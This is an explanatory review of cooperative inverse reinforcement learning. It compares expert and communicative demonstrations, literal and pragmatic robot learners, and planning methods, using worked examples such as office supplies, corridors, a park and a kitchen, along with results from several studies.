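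The teacher and learner could do better, though, if the teacher made two staples only below 41/92, two paperclips only above 51/92, and one of each in between. Two staples would then lower the learner's mean to 0.42, giving it good reason to make 90 staples, and the expected total would be about 51.96. Neither player can achieve this by changing strategy alone, because the teacher gains nothing from different demonstrations while the learner ignores them, and the learner is right to ignore them while the teacher behaves like an expert.

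Hadfield-Menell uses the example of a robot crossing terrain that may contain lava to prove that an equilibrium in a CIRL game need not be the best one. The teacher is equally likely to like lava or to dislike it just as strongly, and this preference affects nothing in the training environment. The learner will later choose between two copies of that environment, one with lava and one without.

An expert who picks at random among equally good routes tells the learner nothing about lava. She has no reason to choose differently, because the learner doesn't look for a message in her choice. If both understood that one route means "likes lava" and another means "dislikes lava", the learner would always choose correctly and the expert would lose nothing. The opposite code would work just as well, but if the two players used different codes, the learner would always choose wrongly.

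Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a similar deadlock in their block-building game. Let b be the learner's initial belief in the first shape, which needs both new blocks at the side. When the learner sees an expert put a block at the side, this belief rises to 2b/(1 + b). If b is below 1/3, the new belief is still below 1/2, however reliable the learner thinks the expert is. The learner then puts its own block on top, and the human who wanted the first shape gets the second. She would also have got the second shape if she had put her block on top, so she can't get the first shape from this learner.

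For games in which the teacher can signal every goal without losing any reward, they prove that one round of best responses leads to an optimal equilibrium. To get past the deadlock, they have the teacher respond to a learner that sometimes makes mistakes, so that even a small change in its belief affects what it is likely to do. They note that one round is not enough in general. It was enough for the office supplies, even though signalling there lowers the teacher's reward by up to 0.11.

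### Will experienced users depart from expert behaviour?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict from Theorem 3 that designers should expect experienced users of such systems to give "demonstrations optimized for fast learning" instead of ones that maximise reward. They warn engineers that a learner that assumes expert demonstrations gives its users a reason to violate that assumption. Wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing bugs, they add, citing an investigation of accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine.

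One NIPS reviewer remarked that the prediction did not seem to follow from what came before it, and the argument does leave a large gap. The theorem is about a teacher who knows exactly how the learner will respond and calculates what to demonstrate. A user might learn from experience instead. If a user with θ = 0.49 makes two staples and receives 90 more, she can see that she would have preferred the mixture, and may try one of each the next time she trains a machine.

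To do that, the teacher has to see what the machine has learned. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. They concluded that teachers adapt their demonstrations to what the robot appears to be learning, and that they lack this guidance when the robot updates only after the session.

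The teacher also needs a reason to depart from expert behaviour. In the office-supplies game, 89 per cent of the possible values of θ give her none, however experienced she is. The game rewards the pair's combined result, including what the teacher makes, rather than fast learning alone. A teacher with θ = 0.445 knows that the learner would do slightly better with 50 of each item, and she could convey this by making one of each. She makes two staples instead because the pair then earns 51.06 in total, compared with 51 if she makes one of each.

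## How can a communicative demonstration be computed, and how much does it help?

The office-supplies game has only three demonstrations and three replies, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could find the teacher's best response by checking every combination. That doesn't work on a map with thousands of possible routes, where the teacher has to plan for both the state of the world and the learner's belief, which changes with every step she takes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single planner with an incomplete view of the state could solve the game for both players. This is exponentially easier than coordinating two players who each have private information, but they still call it a computational challenge.

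Ten years later, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe the general problem as intractable. Their method is exact, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals, teacher actions and learner actions. However, it works only in games like their block-building one, where the teacher can signal every goal without giving up any reward. In other games, the teacher needs an approximation.

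### Matching feature counts

The 2016 approximation assumes, as Abbeel and Ng did, that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so θ is the list of weights. The reward for a path τ is φ(τ)ᵀθ, where φ(τ) gives the path's feature counts.

A learner that believes it is watching an expert does best to reproduce the counts it saw. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the maximum-entropy principle breaks the tie when several lists of weights would lead the learner to the same counts.

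The teacher's algorithm works in the opposite direction. It starts from the true θ and computes φ_θ, the counts that the learner would expect, on average, from a person with those weights. It then chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The part before the minus sign is the reward the teacher earns while demonstrating. The part after it is a penalty for showing counts that differ from those the learner associates with θ, and η sets the weight of that penalty relative to the reward. At η = 0 the teacher is an expert. When η is very large, she ignores her own reward and chooses the path whose counts are closest to those the learner associates with θ.

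Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the correct penalty would be regret, the reward lost because the learner acts on its inferred θ instead of the true one. Regret takes a lot of computation, because the teacher would have to work out what the learner would infer from every candidate path and what it would then do. Squared distance is much easier to compute, since it requires little more than a subtraction.

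The substitution is reasonable because close counts guarantee a small loss of reward, as in Abbeel and Ng's work. However, the distance also penalises differences that do not affect the reward. For example, if one place is worth 3 points per time step and another is worth 2, replacing two steps at the first with three at the second leaves the reward unchanged but adds 13 to the squared distance.

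### A corridor with two peaks

Suppose a corridor has three tiles. Each time step on tile A, at the left end, is worth 3 points, each on tile B, at the right end, is worth 2, and each on the middle tile is worth 0. The teacher starts in the middle and has five moves. To keep the arithmetic short, we consider only four walks: going to A and staying there, going to B and staying there, spending two time steps on each end tile with one in the middle between them, and staying in the middle.

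The learner uses the path rule of Ziebart and colleagues, which gives each walk a probability proportional to exp(λ × reward). With λ = 0.1, the learner expects someone with the teacher's preferences to spend an average of 2.55 steps on A and 1.74 on B, so φ_θ = (2.55, 1.74).

| Walk | Steps on A and B | Reward | Squared distance from φ_θ | Score at η = 0.5 | Score at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
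| A only | 5, 0 | 15 | 9.04 | **10.48** | 5.96 |
| B only | 0, 5 | 10 | 17.11 | 1.44 | −7.11 |
| Both | 2, 2 | 10 | 0.37 | 9.82 | **9.63** |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 9.54 | −4.77 | −9.54 |

An expert goes to A and stays there. The teacher visits both ends once η exceeds about 0.58, although this costs her 5 points.

Suppose the learner initially considers every value from −5 to 5 equally plausible for each end. After the expert's walk, the weights that best explain what the learner saw are 5 for A and −5 for B. It has found the best tile but now thinks B is terrible. After the teacher's walk, its best estimate is about 1.4 for each end. If the learner later starts beside B in a place where A is out of reach, it will avoid B after the expert's walk but go there after the teacher's. Three steps on B then earn 6 points, more than the teacher gave up.

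The teacher's walk also loses some information, because the learner no longer knows that A is better. If the learner starts in the middle, it may choose B and lose a point per step. Which lesson is better therefore depends on where the learner will work.

### The 2016 simulations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the algorithm on a two-dimensional grid. The teacher steers a robot for the first half of the game, starting from the middle of the map, and the learner then takes over from a random position. Each feature is a smooth bump that is highest at its centre and fades with distance, and both players know where the centres are. The weights are drawn at random between −1 and 1, and a bump with a negative weight is a place to avoid.

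In the illustrated example, the expert heads straight for the highest reward and stays there. The learner locates that peak but learns little about the rest of the map. The communicative teacher visits both areas of high reward, and the map the learner infers looks much more like the true one.

For the main experiment, they sampled 500 sets of weights and gave each set to both an expert and a communicative teacher. They did this with 3 features and with 10. The learner always used maximum-entropy IRL, and they chose η by cross-validation before the game began. They measured the result in three ways:

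- the learner's regret when it acted on the inferred reward;
- the difference between the paths that the inferred and true rewards make likely (the KL divergence);
- the distance between the inferred and true rewards across the map.

The communicative teacher did better on all three measures, with F statistics above 962 and p below 0.0001. An F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the variation that the conditions don't explain, so with values this high, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. F doesn't measure the size of the advantage, because it also grows with the number of samples. On the KL divergence and the distance between rewards, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take as a sign that fewer features are easier to teach.

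The three measures were only weakly related (Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when measures agree closely, was 0.47). A learner could therefore do well on one and poorly on another. This is expected, because a wrong belief about the reward can still lead to the right action. Regret matters most in the game because it is the only measure of lost reward.

But none of the measures includes the reward the teacher gives up during the demonstration. In the notation used for the kitchens, the experiment shows that teaching raises L, the learner's later reward. It does not report D + L, the total that a best response maximizes. The formula counts the teacher's own reward, which limits how much she gives up, but a full comparison would subtract her loss from the learner's gain.

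### How much noise should the learner expect?

In a follow-up experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied λ, which controls how close to optimal the learner expects the demonstrator to be. The communicative teacher's demonstrations led to the least regret at intermediate values of λ, when the learner expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. This expectation was inaccurate, since the teacher was not moving at random.

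We can see why in the corridor by comparing the teacher above with another who dislikes B and would lose 2 points for every step there. Each table entry gives the number of steps on A and B that the learner would expect.

| λ | If B is worth 2 | If B is worth −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75, 1.75 | 1.75, 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 2.55, 1.74 | 3.51, 0.61 |
| 1 | 4.95, 0.05 | 5.00, 0.00 |

At λ = 0, the learner expects random walks whatever the teacher wants, so it learns nothing from any walk. At λ = 1, it expects both teachers to stand on A almost all the time, so it can hardly tell them apart. In between, the expected behaviour depends on the value of B, which gives the teacher a way to communicate that value. A learner that allows for some noise expects people to spend more time at their second-best place than at one they dislike, even though an expert would visit neither.

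### When the teacher knows less about the learner

Unlike a human teacher, the simulated teacher had access to the learner's IRL algorithm and its value of λ, and the experimenters had tuned η for it. However, Ho and colleagues found that standard IRL also learns more from people who are trying to teach. Later work has tested how much of the benefit remains when the teacher has less information.

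*Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze et al., 2019) describes the 2016 method as an approximate scheme and offers one with a guarantee. The teacher chooses a new demonstration after each update by the learner. If the teacher knows exactly how the learner updates and the available demonstrations are rich enough, the number of demonstrations needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

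They also built a teacher who does not know the learner's algorithm. After every five demonstrations, she tests the learner's driving in a simulator, then demonstrates on the stretch of road where the learner's reward differs most from hers. The learner improved much faster than with randomly chosen demonstrations.

This strategy failed when the learner could not represent what the teacher wanted. She liked driving in the carpool lane unless police were present, but the learner could only add up separate scores for lanes and police. Because it never improved on that road, she kept choosing it, and the learner's overall performance was worse than with random demonstrations. The problem disappeared with a learner that could represent the preference.

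*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies teachers who show a learner two options and say which is better. If the learner picks the pair, it can't know the answer in advance, so the best it can plan for is to rule out half of the remaining possibilities. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair that rules out three quarters.

In simulations, a learner choosing its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature to reach a set level of agreement with the true reward. With a teacher who always knew the learner's current belief, it needed about 0.8. When four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, it needed 1.1, because they spent rounds on things it already knew. This fell to about 0.95 when the learner began each turn with a statement chosen to correct that teacher's belief about what it had learned.

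Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people teach a simulated robot to lay a table, alternating with a hidden co-teacher. The same kind of statement improved the robot's final agreement with the true reward by 0.30 standard deviations over no statements, a small effect.

### Choosing demonstrations to rule out rewards

*Machine teaching* is the study of how to choose the smallest set of examples that will teach a learner something. Cakmak and Lopes's method, an early application to IRL, chooses the demonstrations that rule out the most reward weights.

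Their algorithm used random sampling to estimate the volume of the set of θ still possible. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that it often stopped too soon. If it showed two equally good actions from the same state, for instance, every remaining θ had to give them exactly equal value. Such a set has zero volume even when it still contains many different rewards, just as a line has no area.

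Brown and Niekum's algorithm uses constraints on θ rather than volumes. It lists the constraints that the teacher's whole policy implies, removes the redundant ones, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining constraints. On 20 random grids with eight features, it chose about 17 state-action pairs on average and took about a second, and the learner then chose a wrong action in 0.7 per cent of states. The volume method, even with ten million samples, chose about 8 pairs in almost three hours, and the learner chose wrong actions in 19 per cent of states.

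Like Cakmak and Lopes's teacher, this one shows only optimal behaviour, so in the corridor she could never show that B is worth visiting. Even if she starts on B, walking to A earns 12 points over five moves and staying earns 10, so every optimal demonstration leads to A. These demonstrations teach the learner how to behave in this corridor, but not in one where A is out of reach. A communicative teacher can show that B is worth visiting by accepting a lower reward, while a machine teacher needs a different kind of feedback or a different corridor.

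*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends Brown and Niekum's approach in both ways. Besides demonstrating, the teacher can compare two paths, correct the robot's path, or stop the robot partway along one. Each piece of feedback implies that one path is at least as good as another.

In one small grid, demonstrations narrowed down the reward fastest when feedback was scarce, because a single demonstration implies that the chosen path is better than many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down the most, because they can also rank paths that no expert would take. In the corridor, for example, the teacher could say that five steps on B are better than five in the middle.

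Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward uncertain in ways that matter in another. For example, no feedback from a corridor without B can reveal what B is worth. Their algorithm therefore first chooses environments that together make all the obtainable constraints available, then chooses feedback within them to cover those constraints.

They tested the algorithm on 50 plain grids and 50 grids with lava, holding back 10 of each to see how well the learned reward transferred. They compared it with a teacher who gave the same amount of feedback, chosen uniformly at random. Over ten repetitions, the algorithm achieved zero regret on the held-back plain grids and nearly zero on the held-back lava grids, while random selection had some regret on both. With demonstrations alone, the algorithm used an average of 4.3 plain grids, compared with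 5.2 for random selection. With emergency stops alone, it used 12.0 lava grids, compared with 15.0.

Emergency stops were also less reliable than the averages on held-back grids suggest. In a map-by-map breakdown of all 50 lava grids, they left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three types each left none. These results all assume a teacher who knows θ and never makes a mistake, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback for later work. Their algorithm minimises the number of environments and then the number of pieces of feedback, so it would treat a demonstration that loses the teacher 5 points the same as one that loses her none.

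## What changes when the learner knows it is being taught?

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two ways a robot could interpret the same walk across a park. The robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person cross the park, staying on the pavement the whole way.

When the grass is allowed, both routes are equally good, so an expert takes each of them half the time. When it is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. A *literal learner* treats every demonstration as an expert demonstration. If it starts with even odds, seeing her on the pavement raises its belief that the grass is forbidden to 2/3, because she is twice as likely to take the pavement when the grass is forbidden. A *pragmatic learner* assumes that she chose her route to inform it. If the grass were allowed, a teacher would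 have walked on it to show that it was. Since she took the pavement, the pragmatic learner is certain that the grass is forbidden.

The difference can change what the learner does. Suppose it can later take a short cut across a lawn, which gains 5 points if grass is allowed and loses 2 if it is forbidden. After seeing the person walk on the pavement, the literal learner expects the short cut to earn 5/3 − 4/3 = 1/3 of a point, so it crosses the lawn. If the grass is forbidden, the person can't prevent this, because she has already kept off the grass and walking on it would only convince the learner that it is allowed. The pragmatic learner stays off. Averaged over the two possibilities, the literal learner earns 1.5 points and the pragmatic one 2.5, provided that the person is teaching.

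In the office-supplies game, the learner had no reason to change its replies when it found out how the teacher really chose. In the example with the mug and the plate, knowing this changes only some of the learner's actions. The teacher walks on to the plate whether it is worth 3 or 5 points, but a literal learner concludes from the walk that it is worth 5. A pragmatic learner considers both values equally likely and expects 4. Like the literal learner, it still fetches a plate that is one step away. But it expects to gain nothing by walking four steps for one, and would lose a point by doing so if the plate is worth 3.

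### Where the reasoning ends

The pragmatic learner responds to a teacher who responds to a literal learner. A teacher who knows her learner is pragmatic could take that into account, the learner could then adjust to her, and so on. In the park example, another round changes nothing, because a teacher with a pragmatic learner still walks on the grass when it is allowed and avoids it when it is forbidden.

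The reasoning takes longer to settle if the teacher is less strict. Milli and Dragan also describe a teacher who picks each demonstration with a probability proportional to the belief in the truth that it would give the learner. When the grass is allowed, walking on it would give a literal learner a belief of 1 in the truth, and keeping to the pavement would give it 1/3. She therefore walks on the grass three times out of four. A learner that knows this and sees her on the pavement gives "forbidden" a probability of 4/5 instead of 2/3. A teacher who knows that then walks on allowed grass five times out of six, so a learner that sees her on the pavement raises its belief in "forbidden" to 6/7. The next round gives 8/9, and the sequence approaches certainty. Once the learner is certain, further rounds change neither the teacher's rule nor the learner's interpretation, and the pair is called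 a fixed point.

Fixed points let a theory skip the endless chain of "she thinks that it thinks". The idea comes from cognitive science, where Shafto and Goodman (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, applied it to people who teach by example. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, brought it into the CIRL game. As in the original game, their teacher informs the learner only when that raises their joint reward. Two equations describe the pair:

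P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ)

Here s is the state, b is the learner's belief before the teacher acts, b′ is its belief afterwards, and a_H and a_R are the actions of the teacher and the learner. Q is the total reward the two can expect from these actions if θ is the true reward parameter. The first equation is the Boltzmann rule from ordinary IRL, except that the value of an action now also depends on the learner's belief. The second is Bayes' rule.

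The equations are circular because Q depends on b′, which the learner will act on, and b′ depends on how the teacher chooses, which in turn depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last time step, where no later action depends on the belief. At each earlier step, they look for a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other. There can be several such pairs, and then the players must also settle on the same one.

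The model assumes that the teacher can infer the learner's belief, at least from its behaviour, and treats her inference errors as part of the noise in her choices. It also lets her see the learner's action before she chooses her own, because people can often tell what a robot is about to do from the start of its movement.

*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) criticises methods of this kind because they pick the best action for each goal separately. Two goals can then have the same action, so the learner can't tell them apart. This is a defect if teaching is meant to identify the truth, but not necessarily in the CIRL game, where only reward counts. Still, it means pragmatic interpretation doesn't guarantee an answer to every question about θ.

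### Soup, salad and sandwiches

Fisac and colleagues tested their solution in a simulated kitchen, where a person and a robot cook together. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast, so the person can't finish either dish alone. The pair earns a reward only for the dish she wants, and she can't tell the robot which one.

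In one case the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. The literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew her recipe. A person who wanted salad could then leave the spinach to the robot, so her waiting gives it little evidence, and it never works out that she wants soup. The pragmatic robot takes into account that she knows it is unsure. If she had wanted salad, she would have added spinach to make that clear, so the robot infers that she wants soup and they finish it together. Her actions are the same in both versions, so the improvement comes entirely from how the robot interprets them.

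The pairs were tested on four recipes, which the robot considered equally likely at first. In the literal pair, the human acted as an expert.

| How reliably the human picks the better action | Literal pair | Pragmatic robot and communicative teacher |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the human is so erratic that neither pair does much better than guessing among four recipes. At β = 2.5, the communicative pair already does about as well as the literal pair does with a human who never makes a mistake.

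Both the human's behaviour and the robot's interpretation differ between the two columns, so the table can't show how much each of them contributes. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varied them separately in a similar cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. The results for communicative teachers were:

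| What the robot expects | Teacher who always picks the best action | Teacher who makes Boltzmann mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A communicative teacher without mistakes | 100% | 96% |
| A communicative teacher with mistakes | 100% | 97% |
| An expert without mistakes | 100% | 97% |
| An expert with mistakes | 75% | 75% |

When the human was teaching, a literal robot that expected a flawless expert did as well as the pragmatic robots. Only the literal robot that expected a noisy expert did worse, presumably because it attributed some of the teacher's signals to error. In this game, whether the human was teaching mattered more than whether the robot was pragmatic. Averaged over the four robots, pairs with a communicative teacher succeeded 94 per cent of the time if she made no mistakes and 91 per cent if she did. Pairs with an expert succeeded 70 and 41 per cent of the time, respectively.

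Malik and colleagues also examined a game with two recipes, in which the teacher signals by waiting. A sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread. Soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. On each turn, each player adds one portion or nothing, and the robot starts with meat. An expert who wants soup is equally likely to add any of the three ingredients, and one who wants a sandwich is equally likely to add meat or bread. So if she adds bread, the robot can give the sandwich a probability of only 3/5.

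In the optimal solution, a teacher who wants soup adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. The robot knows that she would have added tomatoes for soup, so when she waits, it infers that she wants a sandwich. Across games with different numbers of recipes, pairs that followed the optimal solution always made the right dish, while literal pairs failed up to half the time.

### One planner for two players

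The endless chain of beliefs also disappears if a coordinator plans for both players in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator that sees only what both players can see, so it doesn't know θ. At each time step, it gives the learner an action and the teacher a rule that covers every value of θ, such as "walk on the grass if it is allowed, and otherwise take the pavement". The teacher then follows the rule for her own θ. Since the coordinator wrote the rule, it knows exactly what her action reveals about θ.

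The game now has a single decision-maker, the coordinator, who can't see the whole situation, which makes it a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper states that the POMDP has |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a reward parameter, and that the coordinator can match the total reward of any pair of policies in the game. The paper's result that optimal policies need only the current state and the learner's belief follows from this theorem.

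In general, when two cooperating players have private information, a coordinator must track everything each player has privately observed, and general algorithms for this problem take doubly exponential time. In a CIRL game, the only private information is θ, which never changes. The result concerns the best the pair could do if they could agree on a plan before the teacher learns θ, which a person and a robot who have just met can't do.

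The POMDP has few states but many actions, because each of the coordinator's actions includes a complete rule for the teacher. A teacher with |A^H| actions has |A^H| to the power |Θ| possible rules, and the coordinator can combine each rule with any of the learner's actions. In a cooking game with two ingredients, each player has three options, counting "nothing", so the coordinator has 27 actions when there are two recipes and 2,187 when there are six.

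Malik and colleagues found that a planner can build plans for the learner alone instead of searching through the rules. Each plan consists of an action and what the learner does next after each thing the teacher might do. Once a plan is fixed, the teacher's best action for any θ can be worked out directly, because she knows both θ and how the learner will respond.

One plan for the learner is to cross the lawn if the teacher walked on the grass and otherwise stay off it. If walking on the grass is allowed, the teacher does so because it leads to 5 points later, while keeping to the pavement leads to 0. If it is forbidden, she keeps to the pavement. The planner computes these two choices and ignores the other three rules she could have followed. This plan earns 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.5 for "always cross", so the planner selects it. The planner therefore reaches the pragmatic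 interpretation by comparing plans, without reasoning about beliefs about beliefs.

In symbols, the value of a learner's plan σ in a hidden state s (which includes θ) is

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_v(a_H)(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and v(a_H) is the plan with which the learner continues after the teacher's action a_H. Malik and colleagues prove that this calculation never discards an optimal policy and that it makes each planning step cheaper by a factor of |A^H| to the power |Θ|. If they replace the maximum with an average weighted by Boltzmann probabilities, the same method works for a teacher who makes mistakes.

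They timed exact planning with two ingredients:

| Recipes | Combinations for the coordinator | Planning over the teacher's rules | Planning over the learner's plans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

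With a third ingredient, the old method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The improvement also helped approximate planners, which sample possible futures instead of listing them all. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 samples, the average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.63, out of a maximum of 1.

### What is still hard

Removing this factor leaves an ordinary POMDP, which is still hard to solve. Fisac and colleagues point out that solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is known.

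Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the problem is hard even when each round consists of one action by the teacher and one reply by the learner, so the difficulty doesn't come only from planning far ahead. In their game, the learner's policy works like a menu that lists a reply to each action the teacher could take, and she picks the item that best suits her current preference. Adding an item can't make her worse off, but it helps less the longer the menu already is. This property lets efficient algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn over many rounds, apart from a loss that becomes negligible per round. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

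The learner in this work does not need to know that it is being taught. It learns what the teacher's actions mean by trial and error, without a theory of why she chose them. It sees the reward after each round and keeps a separate record, for each of her actions, of which replies have earned high rewards. The teacher calculates a joint plan and changes it rarely, so that the learner has time to catch up. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open how this would work when a preference stays the same over a long interaction.

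*AssistanceZero* reached a far larger scale by training an assistant to respond as well as it could to a fixed model of the human, instead of looking for an equilibrium. The assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft when only the human can see the design. The human model combines imitation of recorded players with planning. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next action, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With the simulated human, the assistant placed about a quarter of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper.

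Participants were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. After someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it broke the others itself. The human model does not reason about what the assistant believes, although this behaviour looks like pragmatic interpretation. Half of the recordings the model learned from show people building with a human helper, so if those people acted differently for the helper's benefit, the model may have picked up some of that. The assistant can recognise teaching only to the extent that it appears in those recordings.

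### When one round is enough

Stopping the chain of reasoning early also saves computation. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) uses three levels: a naive learner, a teacher who assumes that her learner is naive, and a learner that knows the teacher assumes this. The third level provably improves learning, but stopping there could still miss the best solution. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of games in which stopping early still finds the best solution. Their hierarchy has four players, and only the last has to run on a real robot.

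| Player | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| H0, an expert | By the value of each action if she works alone |
| R1, a literal learner | Updates its belief as if the human were H0, then usually picks the best reply |
| H2, a communicative teacher | By the result she can expect after R1's reply |
| R3, a pragmatic learner | Updates its belief as if the human were H2, then picks the best reply |

They first prove a limit on what R1 can learn from one action. Suppose that H0 has k equally good actions for the goal she really has, and that all of them are also among the m equally good actions for another goal. If R1's initial belief in the true goal is b, then after it sees one of the shared actions its belief can't exceed

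m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

however rational it takes the human to be. With k = 1 and m = 2, this is the 2b/(1 + b) of the block-building game. The park is another example. The pavement is the only good route if the grass is forbidden and one of two if it is allowed, so a belief of 1/2 rises to 2/3 and no further.

Suppose the human in the block-building game wants the first shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the robot's initial belief that she wants it is 0.3. If she places a block at the side, a literal robot's belief rises only to 0.6/1.3 ≈ 0.46, so the pair builds the second shape, as it would if she had placed the block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal robot incorrigible here, because nothing the human can do will correct it in time.

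Having H2 respond to an R1 that sometimes makes mistakes breaks the tie between her two openings, as the table shows. Each correctly placed block earns 1 point and each misplaced block loses 1. The entries are the teacher's expected points, with β = 1 for the R1 that makes mistakes.

| What she wants | Side, R1 never errs | Top, R1 never errs | Side, R1 sometimes errs | Top, R1 sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
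| First shape | 0 | 0 | **0.92** | −0.24 |
| Second shape | 2 | 2 | 1.08 | **1.76** |

When paired with the version of R1 that sometimes errs, a teacher who wants the first shape starts at the side, and one who wants the second starts on top. Because R3 knows this, seeing a block at the side raises its belief in the first shape from 0.3 to 1, and it completes that shape for the full 2 points. R3 has to model R1 as making mistakes, but it makes none itself.

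One round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution if the game meets two conditions. First, no action can be among H2's best for more than one goal, so that her action identifies the goal. Second, each of these best actions must still let the pair earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. When both hold, R3 learns the goal from H2's action and then acts as a fully informed robot would. No pair of policies can earn more than that, so neither player can improve by changing strategy alone, and the two policies are also an equilibrium.

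The algorithm works out H2's best actions for each goal in turn. It stops and reports failure if one of these actions is already matched to another goal or would reduce the pair's reward. Otherwise it returns a list that matches signals to goals, and the robot only has to look up the signal it sees. In the mug-and-plate example, the algorithm reports failure for the second reason, because the teacher gives up a point to show that a plate is worth 3.

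Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked the theory without human participants, by calculating the robots' beliefs in the block-building game for a range of initial beliefs and levels of human rationality (β). The guarantee of certainty applies to a perfectly rational teacher, so it matters how quickly the robot's belief approaches certainty as β increases. For an initial belief of 0.3, their formulas give R3 a belief in the first shape, after a block is placed at the side, of 0.49 if it assumes the human has β = 1, 0.66 for β = 2 and 0.93 for β = 5. A literal robot's belief stays below 0.46 throughout.

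A robot that starts out nearly sure of the wrong shape is much harder to correct. With an initial belief of 0.01 in the first shape, R1 almost always builds the second shape whatever it sees, so a teacher who wants the second shape loses only about 0.02 points by starting at the side. Unless that teacher is extremely precise, they will start there nearly half the time, which makes a block at the side weak evidence for the first shape. By the same formulas, R3 would have to assume a β of about 270 for that block to raise its belief above one half. The pragmatic robot is therefore correctable from any initial belief in theory, but if it has a strong wrong belief, it will respond to a single signal only if it assumes the human is almost perfectly precise.

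## Do people demonstrate differently when they mean to teach?

A pragmatic learner draws strong conclusions from a demonstration because it assumes that the person chose the demonstration to inform. This assumption will mislead the learner if people perform a task the same way whether or not anyone is learning from them. In 2016, Ho and colleagues tested whether teaching changes how people perform a task by asking some participants only to do it and others to show a partner how it worked. They also built a model of showing so that they could compare its predictions with people's choices.

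### Doing, observing and showing

The model links three probabilities:

P_doing(path | θ) = product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the actions along the path

P_observing(θ | path) ∝ P_doing(path | θ) · P(θ)

P_showing(path | θ) ∝ P_observing(θ | path)^α

Someone just doing the task follows the Boltzmann rule. An observer who expects this infers the reward parameter θ by Bayes' rule, as a literal learner would. Someone showing the task favours the paths that would most strongly convince this observer of the true θ. At α = 0 she picks a path at random. At α = 1 she picks paths in proportion to how strongly the observer would then believe in the true θ, like the less strict teacher in the park. At very high values of α she always picks the most convincing path.

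The idea comes from research on teaching by example. Someone who draws three even numbers at random from a finite set, putting each one back, is as likely to get 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a learner who sees only 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that "even number" means the number 2.

Ho and colleagues prove that showing and doing can differ even when every path ends at the right place. On a grid three tiles wide and two tiles high, a demonstrator starts on the bottom middle tile, and the reward is at X in the top left corner or at Y in the top right. She can reach X by going left and then up, or up and then left. Both routes take two steps, so someone who only wants to get there has no reason to prefer either.

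Suppose she makes a good move 90 per cent of the time, choosing equally often between them if there are two, and spreads the other 10 per cent over the remaining moves.

| Path to X | Probability if she wants X | Probability if she wants Y | Observer's belief in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up | 0.405 | 0.010 | 0.976 |
| Up, then left | 0.405 | 0.0225 | 0.947 |

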